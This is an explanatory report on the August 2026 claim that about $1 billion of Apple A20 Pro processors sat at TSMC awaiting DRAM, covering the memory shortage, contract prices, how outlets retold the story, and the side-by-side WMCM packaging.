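# The August 2026 report that $1 billion of Apple A20 Pro chips sat at TSMC waiting for memory

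## How an iPhone processor is made, and why memory was scarce in 2026

In August 2026 Tim Culpan, a technology journalist in Taipei, reported that about $1 billion of Apple's newest phone processors sat unfinished at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, because the memory to go with them had not arrived. 9to5Mac's *DRAM shortage reportedly delaying iPhone 18 Pro production, Apple concerned about supply* was one of many articles that repeated the claim. Within a week Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, disputed that TSMC held a stockpile of that size, though he accepted that memory was short, according to tbreak.

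Apple designed the A20 Pro processor for the iPhone 18 Pro models. Culpan's claim depends on the order in which companies assemble such a chip, and on a memory shortage that began outside the phone business.

### From wafer to phone

Apple designs its processors but owns no chip factories, so TSMC makes them. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Over several months, its machines deposit, pattern and etch one layer after another until the wafer holds hundreds of identical copies of the chip. A saw then cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. Recent iPhone processors cover about 100 square millimetres, and by the usual geometric estimate a little over 600 dies fit on one wafer. Some dies will have flaws, and the share that works is called the yield.

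The A20 Pro is the first chip made on N2, TSMC's first 2-nanometre process. The number refers to a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip. According to Culpan, whom 9to5Mac quoted, this stage was going well in both volume and yield, and the problem arose later.

A bare die can't be used in a phone because it is brittle and its contacts are too fine for a circuit board. Packaging connects dies to each other and to larger contacts that a machine can solder. TSMC both makes the A20 Pro die and packages it. It uses a new packaging method, WMCM, that joins the processor and its memory in a single package, so the memory has to be on hand when packaging begins, as Cult of Mac explained.

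The package goes from TSMC to a factory that solders it to the phone's main logic board, the circuit board that also holds the storage, the modem and the power-management chips. Apple hires contract manufacturers, including Foxconn of Taiwan and BYD of China, to build its devices. They add the screen, battery, cameras and case, then test and box the phone.

Two features of this chain matter for the August report. First, a wafer spends months in the factory, so chip production for a phone that goes on sale in autumn has to start in spring or early summer, and Apple has to order wafers well before the last of the other parts arrive. Second, a phone can't ship until it has every component, so one late part delays the whole phone, even if that part is cheap and the others are expensive.

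### What DRAM does, and who makes it

The late part in Culpan's account was DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), a device's working memory. It holds the running program and the data that program is using, such as an open web page or a photo being edited. The processor constantly reads from and writes to DRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Phones store photos and apps on a different kind of chip, NAND flash, which keeps its contents without power.

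A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it, which is why this memory is called "dynamic". A DRAM factory therefore specialises in making billions of deep, narrow capacitors and transistors that leak as little as possible. A processor needs transistors that switch fast, under a dozen or more layers of wiring. Making both on the same wafer is possible, but for gigabytes of memory it would cost far more, and both the memory and the processor would perform worse. So the two became separate industries, and Apple has to buy from both.

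Apple has few memory suppliers to choose from. It buys from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, which also supply nearly everyone else. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) put their DRAM revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $61 billion, $38.6 billion and $36 billion respectively. The whole industry took in about $154.7 billion, according to the press release in Hartware's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, so the three companies had roughly 88% of the total.

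These companies make several kinds of DRAM. Phones use LPDDR, a low-power kind. Servers and PCs mostly use DDR5. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM dies mounted next to the processor so that data can move very quickly between the memory and the processor. TSMC could not have switched its N2 lines to DRAM to help Apple, but memory makers can shift factory space between kinds of DRAM much more easily, and they did so in 2025 and 2026.

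### Where the phone memory went

The shortage started with spending on data centres. In August 2026 the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce estimated that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% that year, and that DRAM and NAND flash together would account for 47% of it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the share would reach 68% in 2027. Some of this growth results from the shortage itself, because higher prices raise the cost of the same number of memory chips. Even so, buyers with budgets of that size can outbid almost any phone maker.

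HBM worsened the shortage by reducing the total number of bits that memory makers could produce. S&P Global (2026) reported, citing a Micron executive, that HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio grows with each generation. If a memory maker with capacity for 100 wafers moves ten of them from conventional DRAM to HBM, it loses ten wafers' worth of conventional bits and gains, at best, as many HBM bits as a little over three wafers of conventional DRAM would hold. Its total bit output falls by nearly 7%, even though it processes as many wafers as before.

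The 2026 figures do not quite fit the common explanation that memory makers chased HBM for the profit. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that HBM sold at close to the same price as conventional DRAM but cost roughly three times as much to make. If so, a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of ordinary server memory. The second-quarter results point the same way. According to Evertiq, revenue rose 65.5% at Micron, which favoured server DRAM, and 37.9% at SK Hynix, which had the largest proportion of HBM. Manufacturers kept making HBM partly because of earlier commitments. Micron, for one, had promised its entire 2026 output to customers before the year began. TechInsights also expected the premium on HBM to widen later in the decade.

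Demand for ordinary server memory therefore put at least as much pressure on the same factories. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do much of their work on general-purpose servers with conventional processors. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) described these servers and their DDR5 modules as the main memory platform for such work. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker outside the big three that reportedly held supply talks with Apple, earned more from servers than from phones for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026).

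Phone makers also had to compete with cloud companies for LPDDR itself, as well as for factory space. Electricity is a large cost in a data centre, and memory that saves a phone's battery also saves power in a server. Hartware's press release listed LPDDR5X, the generation in recent expensive phones, among the products whose shipments AI servers had pushed up in the second quarter. SK Hynix planned to sell more LPDDR5 in a module format made for AI servers, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October results.

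Contracts tied up much of the remaining memory supply. By October, SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers pay deposits, and prices move within an agreed band. The company told analysts that its DRAM and HBM were in effect sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Those agreements mostly concern later years, so they explain why nobody expected quick relief better than they explain what Apple could get in August 2026. Phone brands had made their own arrangements at the end of 2025, but it is not publicly known how far Apple had protected itself in this way. When an analyst asked on Apple's July earnings call about pricing and whether it would sign multi-year supply agreements, Tim Cook,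 then its chief executive, answered only the part about pricing (Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*).

Memory makers were building more factories to ease the shortage. SK Hynix committed about $714 billion to three sites in South Korea, and Samsung announced a new complex. TechInsights' *AI Memory Investment, Apple Price Increases, IBM 0.7nm and Physical AI* (2026) still forecast no meaningful new supply before late 2027, and noted that the two companies were now competing with each other for builders, equipment, power and water. On its June results call, which moomoo reposted, Micron cited long construction times, too few skilled tradespeople, permits and energy supply as obstacles. It added that each new generation of DRAM technology brings a smaller gain in bits per wafer than the last, so growth in supply depends more and more on new floor space.

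Memory makers also have a commercial reason to expand slowly, because they have often built too much in good years and sold at a loss in bad ones. SK Hynix planned to put up the shells of its new factories early, but open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand required, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This is a sensible plan for SK Hynix, though it doesn't help anyone waiting for phone memory.

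How long the shortage will last is harder to predict. SK Hynix expects it to persist through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), and Micron expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028. Both companies profit when customers believe these forecasts and commit early, so the forecasts deserve less weight. TrendForce, which does not sell memory, also expects prices to keep rising, but more slowly, by 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 and by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*).

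### What it did to prices

Large buyers negotiate a contract price for DRAM with each supplier, usually every quarter, instead of paying the daily market price. TrendForce, which surveys these contract prices, forecast that they would rise 90% to 95% for conventional DRAM overall in the first quarter of 2026, according to EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*.

Phone memory rose a little later. Wccftech gave an increase of 58% to 63% for LPDDR5X in the first quarter. For the second, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated another 78% to 83%. By the third quarter the pace had dropped sharply, to between 8% and 13% for phone DRAM in general, in TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). Multiplied together, the increases look like this:

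| Quarter of 2026 | Rise on the previous quarter | Price, if the last quarter of 2025 = 100 | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 58–63% | 158–163 | Wccftech |
| April to June | 78–83% | 281–298 | TrendForce |
| July to September | 8–13% | 304–337 | TrendForce |

These are estimates of an average, and they change. Earlier in the spring, TrendForce had expected a second-quarter rise of 93% to 98%. But these details matter little when the price tripled in nine months. LPDDR5 cost around $10 a gigabyte before the second-quarter increase, according to a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Wccftech. At that price, the 12 gigabytes now typical of an expensive phone cost about $120, and a further 80% rise would have brought that to more than $200. Apple negotiates its own terms and may well have paid a different price.

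Memory makers earned large profits during the shortage. Micron reported a gross margin of 87% for its latest quarter, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), and SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for July to September.

High prices and a general shortage do not by themselves establish that Apple ran out of memory. On 3 August, in the same month that Culpan reported Apple was short of memory, TrendForce described phone makers as having largely finished restocking. They held 12 to 14 weeks of memory on average and had stopped accepting whatever price a supplier named. They kept buying partly to meet their contracted volumes and so keep their priority for 2027. In September, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) again found buyers' stocks rising, but expected supply to stay tight into the following year. Apple could still have been short, since an average can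 hide one company with too little, and memory stocked for last year's phone may not suit this year's.

### The shortage reaches Apple

The shortage certainly cost Apple money. In June 2026 the company raised the prices of its Macs and iPads and blamed memory, according to *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026). Companies of Apple's size usually have the bargaining power to avoid the worst of a component shortage, or the margins to absorb it without raising prices. Cook told analysts on 30 July that Apple had "reluctantly raised prices" and called the rise in memory costs a "hundred-year flood".

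Excluding a one-off tariff refund, Apple's gross margin fell from 49.3% in the March quarter to 48.1% in the June quarter. Kevan Parekh, the finance chief, said that memory accounted for more than the entire fall. The margin would have fallen further if Apple had not still been using memory it had bought earlier at lower prices. Cook expected this benefit to shrink after September.

On the same call, shortly before Culpan's report, however, Cook named the advanced manufacturing processes used to make Apple's processors, rather than memory, as the main supply constraint. Apple expected shortages of the iPhone, Mac and iPad to get considerably worse in the September quarter. iPhones and Macs had sold better than Apple forecast, and the supply chain had little slack left to catch up. Cook did say that having more than the present three DRAM suppliers "would help us on the supply side", so Apple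 was evidently thinking about memory supply too.

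## Tracing the report to its source

Culpan published the original report in his newsletter, Culpium, on Wednesday 5 August, six days after that call. 9to5Mac, MacRumors, Tom's Hardware, TechSpot, TechRadar and several smaller sites soon repeated the $1 billion figure, all crediting him. None mentioned a second source for the stockpile or a comment on it from Apple or TSMC.

### The newsletter and its author

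In the public opening of Culpium's *Apple is Scrambling for DRAM Weeks Ahead of Ultra, iPhone 18 Launch*, Culpan wrote that Apple and its suppliers were scrambling for memory, and that the phones' assemblers were working with Apple to rush shipments. In the subheading, he described processor wafers as "on the shelves awaiting packaging". The $1 billion figure isn't in this opening. Readers had to subscribe, which was free at the time, to learn which assemblers and factories he meant, what TSMC held in inventory and how many phones Apple planned to make.

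Most people therefore learned of the figure second-hand. The longest quotation from the subscriber-only part is in Christoffel's 9to5Mac article, *iPhone 18 Pro could have limited availability right after launch*, which reproduces several sentences.

Culpan was a technology reporter at Bloomberg from 2006 to 2016 and a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion until 2024, according to Ghost Island Media, a podcast producer that interviewed him in Taiwan in 2026. He has lived there for 25 years. When he relaunched Culpium in late 2025, he promised readers exclusive news and investigations drawing on "public and non-public sources".

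At least one of Culpan's earlier exclusives about TSMC held up. In January 2026 he reported that Nvidia had probably overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer for at least a few quarters of 2025. His later analysis of TSMC's data, in Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, put Nvidia ahead for the whole year, at $23.3 billion to Apple's $20.7 billion. This suggests he has good sources on TSMC's dealings with its customers, but it doesn't confirm the August claim.

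Several outlets called Culpan an analyst, but he calls himself a journalist. The label affects how readers interpret the $1 billion figure, because analysts often calculate such figures from a model of a company, while reporters more often get them from people who have seen the numbers. It is unclear which Culpan did.

### What Culpan reported, and on whose word

Culpan usually marks what others have told him with phrases such as "I am told" or "my sources tell me". He used one when reporting that the A20 Pro's volume and yields were good. The next two sentences, about the wafers waiting for DRAM and TSMC "sitting on around $1 billion of Apple processors", have no attribution.

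The claim about the pile-up probably came from the same people as the claim about yields, since Culpan moved straight from one to the other. The source of the dollar figure is less clear. MacRumors' *Apple Scrambling to Secure Memory Ahead of iPhone 18 Pro Launch* said Culpan "estimates" it, and PhoneArena's *iPhone 18 Pro's ambitious A20 Pro chip is now causing problems* also called it an estimate.

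Elsewhere, Culpan tended to explain where his numbers came from. In Culpium's *Inside Apple's Chipflation Dilemma*, written shortly after Apple's June price rises, he put the cost of the memory in each iPhone at more than $130, up from $30, and credited "my discussions with sources". He labelled the totals for Nvidia and Apple as Culpium's analysis. In the sentence about the $1 billion, he neither credited sources nor labelled the figure as Culpium's analysis.

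He did offer some public evidence. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, had told investors on the second-quarter earnings call that inventory days, a measure of how long stock sits before it is sold, had risen by seven to 87. TechSpot presented this as a clue to the build-up, and tbreak attributed the same interpretation to Culpan. MacTrast's *DRAM Shortage Spurs Apple to Cut Back on Its 2026 Hardware Shipments* (2026) reproduced Kuo's rebuttal, in which he also called the earnings the report's "supporting evidence".

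Culpan may have had the figure from a source and used the accounts to support it, or he may have worked it out himself, partly from the accounts. MacRumors' wording suggests he worked it out himself, which is also the safer assumption. If so, the $1 billion figure is less well supported than the pile-up, because someone close to the packaging lines could know that wafers were waiting for memory without knowing their total value.

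Culpan cited his sources for the claim that memory shipments were being rushed. He also reported that Apple and its assemblers "remain confident that they can meet initial demand" for the phones, but worried that delivery times for online orders would lengthen quickly and that shops would run out. This forecast was much milder than some later headlines suggested.

Finally, Apple had told assemblers that it planned to build about 200 million phones over the life of the generation, counting the iPhone 18, the iPhone 18 Pro models and the foldable phone, then known as the iPhone Ultra. The Ultra would account for less than 10%, and the Pro and standard models would split the rest evenly. That works out to fewer than 20 million Ultras and between 90 and 100 million phones for each of the other two groups.

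People at Foxconn or BYD would know first-hand about the rushed shipments, the mood before the launch and the production plan. They would be less likely to know what TSMC had in stock, although they would notice if packaged processors arrived late. Culpan named none of his sources, but somebody told him about volume and yields on N2, so his sources may have included someone at TSMC or in the part of Apple that deals with it.

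### How three outlets retold it

Tom's Hardware and TechSpot published their versions on 6 August, and TechRadar followed on 10 August. All three kept the core of the story but differ in the surrounding details.

| Outlet | Added or passed on | Changed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, 6 August | Apple's lobbying over the Chinese memory maker CXMT; a figure of 245 million iPhones shipped in 2025 | Has the C2 modem waiting as well; sets 200 million lifetime units beside one year's shipments |
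| TechSpot, 6 August | Factory sites; TSMC's inventory days; the 200 million split by model | Has N2 "booked out" where Culpan had written "almost"; puts the standard iPhone 18 in the coming launch |
| TechRadar, 10 August | A comparison of the old and new packaging; a failed approach to CXMT | Repeats the comparison with 245 million; describes a stockpile of wafers while arguing that Apple can't stockpile |

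Tom's Hardware's *$1 billion of iPhone 18 Pro chips 'on the shelves awaiting packaging'* said Apple was trying to finish packaging "the A20 Pro and C2 chips". The C2 is Apple's modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network. The sentences that Christoffel quoted concern only the A20 Pro, and no other outlet mentioned a modem in connection with the delay. Before the launch, TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 18 Preview* listed the C2 as a possible component, separately from the processor. Most likely, Tom's Hardware added a rumour about the phone's components to its account of the delay, and there is no good reason to believe that modems were waiting too.

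Tom's Hardware also called the A20 Pro the first chip to use N2, which matches Culpan's own wording, "the first chip to be manufactured on TSMC's N2 node". TechSpot, MacRumors and Cult of Mac described it more narrowly as Apple's first N2 chip. Culpan's February post on N2 contradicts both versions. It reported that Apple was the first customer for N2 and was initially using it for chips for an upcoming MacBook. If that was right, the A20 Pro is only the first iPhone processor made on N2. Other companies, including AMD, MediaTek and Qualcomm, were also increasing production on 2-nanometre technology, as tbreak noted. The more products share N2, the less anyone can infer about any one of them from TSMC's overall inventory.

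TechSpot gave the fullest paraphrase of the subscribers' part and is probably the most useful of the three. It named the two sites where TSMC makes N2 wafers, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and reported that Kaohsiung would be the main one for Apple. Its description of the packaging is more doubtful. It said TSMC was still testing WMCM on pilot lines at Longtan and would do most of the work at Chiayi once that site was fully running, but pilot lines could hardly package processors for millions of phones due within weeks. TrendForce had described TSMC as upgrading existing equipment at Longtan to add WMCM capacity, which fits the launch timing better.

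TechSpot also overstated one of Culpan's earlier claims. It credited him with reporting that customers had booked all N2 capacity through the end of 2027, but he had written in February that large allotments were close to sold out and that bookings were still available.

TechRadar's *TSMC reportedly has $1 billion of Apple chips awaiting delivery of DRAM* mainly added an explanation of why the new packaging made Apple more vulnerable. TechRadar argued that with WMCM, Apple could no longer have processors made first and memory added later. Yet the article's opening lines describe about $1 billion of finished wafers waiting for memory. Either TSMC can set wafers aside until memory arrives, in which case Apple can stockpile at that stage, or the reported stockpile did not exist.

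The two outlets that added CXMT to the story differed on Apple's dealings with the company. Tom's Hardware reported that Apple was lobbying in Washington for permission to buy from CXMT, while TechRadar reported that Apple's approach had ended without a deal. Neither account seems to come from Culpan's post. TweakTown's *$1 billion in TSMC chips for Apple's new iPhone 18* referred to the failed deal as a separate story the site had covered earlier the same day.

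TweakTown introduced an error by describing the new chips as using InFO-PoP, the older packaging method in which the memory sits on top of the processor. Culpan had specified WMCM. TweakTown may have confused the A20 Pro with the plain A20, the chip for the standard iPhone 18. Saleem's *Apple A20 Chip Likely To Miss Out On New WMCM Packaging Tech* had reported a rumour that the plain A20 would stay on the older packaging because of the DRAM shortage, and TweakTown's *Apple A20 chip to skip TSMC's WMCM tech amid DRAM shortages* carried the same rumour. TweakTown's article on the stockpile also called the waiting chips A20s.

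### The standard iPhone 18 and the 200 million

Versions of the report disagree about when the standard iPhone 18 was due, and this discrepancy began with Culpan. His opening listed the iPhone 18 with the iPhone 18 Pro and the Ultra as phones due in less than six weeks, and TechSpot repeated this. Christoffel noted that Apple had reportedly moved the standard model to early 2027. Cult of Mac's *Apple faces iPhone 18 Pro DRAM shortage weeks before launch* also expected it in spring 2027.

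They were right about the autumn. Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max with the A20 Pro on 9 September. The only other new iPhone that day was the foldable, now named iPhone Duo, according to iFixit's *iPhone 18 Pro*. In November MacRumors was still reporting rumours about the standard model.

The 200 million figure can still be right, because a plan for a whole generation can include a phone that arrives six months after the others. By Culpan's split, though, the autumn models account for only 100 to 110 million of those units, which Apple would sell over the models' whole time on the market. Nearly half of the planned phones therefore had no part in the autumn launch.

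The comparison with 2025 is less defensible. Tom's Hardware compared the 200 million with more than 245 million shipments in 2025, which it attributed to the iPhone 17 range. Apple only began selling the iPhone 17 in September of that year, so the 245 million is almost certainly the total for all iPhones shipped that year, including older models. The 200 million covers a single generation over several years.

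Nothing in Culpan's report supports the idea that Apple is planning for a drop of about 18%, though the two figures seem to show one when placed side by side. TechRadar repeated the comparison and concluded that there wasn't "much room for error". That conclusion would be odd even if the figures had measured the same thing, because a company that plans to build fewer phones needs less memory.

Other retellings made the story more dramatic. TweakTown changed "around" $1 billion to "over", as did *DRAM shortage for millions of Apple A20 Pro threatens launch* (Brecher, 2026), which also raised the possibility of a late launch. PhoneArena wrote that the hold-up was already delaying the assembly of circuit boards and phones, whereas MacRumors had written only that it could compress the schedule. Each change is small, but someone who read only the later versions would think the shortage was worse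 than Culpan described.

### How much the three articles add

A report counts as evidence to the extent that it would be less likely to appear if the claim were false. Culpan's newsletter post is some evidence for the stockpile, because he has sources and a reputation to lose. The articles in Tom's Hardware, TechSpot and TechRadar add very little. None of them reported any checking of its own, so once his post was out, all three would probably have run much the same story whether or not the wafers existed.

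The articles are more useful as a record of what Culpan wrote. TechSpot, MacRumors, Cult of Mac and PhoneArena all give the same split of the 200 million phones, so the split almost certainly comes from the newsletter. A detail that appears in only one article, such as the C2 modem, more likely began with that outlet.

When tbreak covered the dispute, it cited TechRadar for Culpan's argument, so its readers got the argument third hand. Kuo was the first person to respond with his own information about Apple's supply chain. He disputed the stockpile the day TechRadar's article appeared.

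## How the A20 Pro is joined to its memory, and where a shortage stops the work

Culpan and Kuo disagreed about the stockpile, but both expected TSMC to use WMCM. Kuo had predicted the change in a research note a year earlier, according to MacRumors' *A20 Chips in iPhone 18 Models Again Rumored to Feature New Design*. The packaging method determines when TSMC needs the memory, and therefore where unfinished chips would pile up if it arrived late.

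### The stacked package in earlier iPhones

For about ten years TSMC packaged iPhone processors with InFO-PoP, short for "integrated fan-out, package on package". The memory comes in a package of its own, which sits on top of the processor's package. TSMC builds the lower package roughly like this:

1. TSMC cuts the finished wafer into dies and keeps the ones that passed their tests.
2. On a temporary glass disc, called a carrier, it grows tall copper pillars around each spot where a die will go.
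3. A machine places the dies between the pillars with their contacts facing up.
4. TSMC covers everything with moulding compound, a black epoxy. Once the epoxy hardens, a grinder takes it down until the dies' contacts and the tops of the pillars show.
5. On this flat surface TSMC builds the redistribution layer, which consists of thin films of copper wiring and insulating polymer. The wires start at the die's tiny, crowded contacts and spread out past its edges to larger ones, hence the name "fan-out".
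6. TSMC adds solder balls to the larger contacts, removes the carrier and exposes the other ends of the pillars.
7. A saw cuts the disc into separate processor packages.

The memory package then goes on top, and its signals run down the copper pillars, through the redistribution layer and into the processor. With stacked packages, either the packaging company or the phone assembler can attach the memory, and it is not clear who did it for Apple.

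iFixit's *iPhone 16 Pro Chip ID*, which lists the chips on that phone's circuit boards, has an example. A Micron LPDDR5X package sits over the A18 Pro. Micron's part number includes "1G64", meaning about a billion addresses of 64 bits each, or 8 gigabytes with a 64-bit connection to the processor.

The lower package matters most to the August report because TSMC can finish, test and store it without having any memory on hand.

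### The side-by-side package in the A20 Pro

Apple confirmed the new layout in its September announcement, which described "custom packaging" that places the silicon die side by side with the memory. Apple has not confirmed the name WMCM, which TechSpot used for the packaging in its launch coverage, as analysts and leakers had earlier.

TSMC has published much less about WMCM than about InFO, and the exact order of the steps isn't public. This is the likeliest version:

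1. TSMC builds the redistribution layer on a carrier disc.
2. It cuts up the processor wafer, picks out the good dies and places each one face down on the wiring, with its memory beside it. Tiny solder bumps make the connections.
3. Moulding compound flows under and around the chips and hardens.
4. TSMC removes the carrier and adds solder balls underneath.
5. A saw cuts the disc into packages, each containing a processor and its memory.

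The main uncertainty is whether TSMC builds the wiring first and then places the chips on it, or embeds both chips in moulding compound and then builds the wiring over them, as it does with InFO. Two reports make the wiring-first order more likely, though neither is conclusive. TweakTown's *Apple iPhone 18 with A20 chip could switch to wafer-level multi-chip module* linked WMCM with moulded underfill, a compound that fills the narrow gap beneath a chip sitting on solder bumps. A chip that receives its wiring after moulding has no such gap. 9to5Mac's *Beyond 2nm* quoted the analyst Jeff Pu of GF Securities, who expected equipment and steps similar to those of CoWoS-L, a TSMC process that places chips on existing wiring.

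It is also unclear whether the memory reaches TSMC as a bare stack of dies or already in a thin package of its own. A 12-gigabyte phone normally needs several DRAM dies, which the memory maker stacks. Apple said the design was inspired by its M-series processors for Macs, which use packaged memory beside the processor.

The A20 Pro seems to be one processor die plus memory. Apple's announcement refers to a single silicon die beside the memory, and the leaked die image that Notebookcheck described shows the CPU and GPU cores together. Some articles had predicted that Apple would split the processor into separate CPU and GPU dies, which WMCM may well allow. AppleInsider thought a split would let Apple mix and match parts and waste less silicon.

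### The DRAM does not come from the processor's wafer

Many articles wrongly said that WMCM puts the memory on the chip wafer. MacRumors wrote that the memory would be "integrated directly onto the same wafer" as the CPU and GPU, whereas previously it had sat next to the chip on a silicon interposer. Saleem and TechRadar also described the memory as being placed on the wafer.

TSMC does not make DRAM on the A20 Pro's wafer. If it did, it would not need the deliveries that Culpan reports it was waiting for. It also could not place finished DRAM beside each processor on that wafer, because the only space between neighbouring processors is a narrow lane for the saw.

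The term "wafer-level" probably caused the confusion. In packaging, it means that TSMC processes a whole disc of packages at once and then cuts them apart. The disc is the size of a silicon wafer and fits similar machines, but it consists of wiring, moulding compound and chips from other wafers. InFO is also wafer-level packaging in this sense.

MacRumors also described the old design incorrectly. A reader pointed out in the comments that InFO-PoP was already vertical and that the new method probably meant a switch to a side-by-side layout. Apple's announcement a year later confirmed this.

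### The comparison with data-centre chips

TechRadar called WMCM an extension of CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), the packaging TSMC uses for AI processors such as Nvidia's. In CoWoS, TSMC sets a processor and several stacks of HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of dense wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate, which resembles a small circuit board. The interposer is silicon in the original version, but in CoWoS-L it is mostly moulding compound and redistribution layers, with small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be finest.

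Pu made a narrower comparison than TechRadar, saying that the WMCM line would resemble CoWoS-L without the substrate step. 9to5Mac added that the technique needs neither an interposer nor a substrate. In the A20 Pro, the redistribution layer replaces both by connecting the processor to the memory and carrying signals out to the solder balls.

A phone doesn't need silicon wiring because it has far fewer data connections. One HBM stack has 1,024 or 2,048, depending on the generation, and an AI processor uses several stacks. The A20 Pro appears to have 96 in total. A redistribution layer can easily carry that many, costs less than silicon, and adds very little height.

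The comparison with CoWoS is useful in one respect, since an AI processor can't leave the packaging line without its HBM either. But the A20 Pro uses LPDDR, and Pu expected TSMC to give WMCM its own line, so the comparison could mislead readers into thinking that the iPhone was waiting for HBM or that Apple was competing with Nvidia for the same packaging lines. One could just as well call WMCM a side-by-side form of InFO, which also has no interposer or substrate.

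### Why Apple changed the design

Heat is the reason Apple has explained most fully. In the old package, memory covered the top of the processor, so heat leaving through the top had to pass through the DRAM, which works less well when hot. With the memory to one side, the processor can touch the phone's vapour chamber, a flat sealed vessel in which water evaporates at the hot spot and condenses elsewhere. Lilly (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro Teardown Reveals Brilliant Upgrades And Costly Repair Traps*, noted that Apple had also mounted the chip on the outside of the logic board to give heat a direct path.

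Apple claims up to 40% better sustained performance than the iPhone 17 Pro, but hasn't published a figure for the packaging alone. Some of the gain comes from other changes. The vapour chamber has three times the surface area of the old one, TechSpot reported that the cooling system contains more graphite and copper, and the chip is made on a newer process.

The new layout also leaves room for more connections to memory. In a stacked package, every memory signal has to go around the processor die through copper pillars, and only a limited number of pillars fit along the edges. Apple says the A20 Pro's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move to and from memory each second, is 50% higher than the A19 Pro's.

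Bandwidth is especially important for AI models that run on the phone. To produce each word or part of a word, a language model typically reads most of its stored parameters from memory, and the processor often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. If bandwidth were the only limit, a model that produced 20 words a second on the old chip would produce 30 on the new one. Apple's product page lists the extra bandwidth among the phone's AI features.

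The two other motives TechRadar gave, more DRAM and lower latency (the wait before data starts to arrive), are unconvincing for this phone. The reported capacity is 12 gigabytes, no more than in the previous Pro models, although side-by-side packaging may make it easier to add memory later. Wiring contributes little to latency, because a signal crosses a few millimetres of it in well under a nanosecond, whereas DRAM takes tens of nanoseconds to respond. MacRumors' *Leaked A20 Pro Image Hints at iPhone 18 Pro Performance Gains* listed low latency as an advantage of the old stacked design.

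In exchange, Apple gave up some flexibility. WMCM requires it to choose each processor's memory supplier and capacity before packaging starts, whereas InFO-PoP let it choose late in the process. A fault in a WMCM package can also ruin both the processor and the memory, which is now expensive and hard to replace, while damage to the lower package in a stacked design loses TSMC only the processor.

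### LPDDR5X or LPDDR6

Reports before the launch disagreed about the A20 Pro's memory. In June an image that supposedly showed the iPhone 18 Pro's motherboard circulated on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The leaker Ice Universe said the chip used LPDDR6 memory, the newest generation, over a 96-bit connection. AppleInsider thought the image probably came from a 23 June hack of an iPhone factory run by the Indian conglomerate Tata, because it had confirmed that the stolen files included logic board designs for the phone.

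Others read the same material differently. According to Notebookcheck, the apparent original source of the diagram said that Apple would stay with LPDDR5X. *A20 Pro Won't Break Apple's Long-Held Tradition* (Sohail, 2026) also reported in July that Apple would use six memory channels instead of moving to LPDDR6. Just before the launch, MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Chip Leak Indicates Major GPU and Memory Bandwidth Improvements* (2026) described another leak with 96-bit LPDDR5X, up from 64 bits on the A19 Pro.

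The A20 Pro's memory interface is almost certainly 96 bits wide. Apple called it the widest in an iPhone, and going from 64 to 96 bits gives exactly 50% more bandwidth if each connection runs at the same speed. A 64-bit interface could only match that increase with LPDDR5X running at a speed that no supplier sells.

The width is consistent with both LPDDR5X and LPDDR6, since six 16-bit LPDDR5X channels or four 24-bit LPDDR6 channels make 96 bits. The bandwidth is little help in distinguishing them, because LPDDR6 starts at a higher speed but only 256 of every 288 bits it transfers are ordinary data. The figures below assume that the A19 Pro's memory ran at 9,600 million transfers a second, a common speed for LPDDR5X in expensive phones.

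| Memory | Million transfers per second, per connection | Usable bandwidth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit LPDDR5X | 9,600 | 76.8 GB/s | – |
| 96-bit LPDDR5X | 9,600 | 115.2 GB/s | +50% |
| 96-bit LPDDR6 | 10,667 | 113.8 GB/s | +48% |

Apple could have rounded 48% up to 50%. If the A19 Pro's memory was slower than this, the gain from LPDDR6 would have been well above 50%, and Apple's figure would be evidence for LPDDR5X.

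The one physical argument for LPDDR6 is based on package size. The technology blog KOCPC cited a leaker who calculated that a 96-bit LPDDR5X package would be 15% to 20% larger than a 64-bit one, while LPDDR6 would fit in the old size. The leaked drawings showed no large increase. But a comparison with the old package is less informative now that the memory sits beside the processor instead of on top of it, because the memory maker can change the package's shape and contacts.

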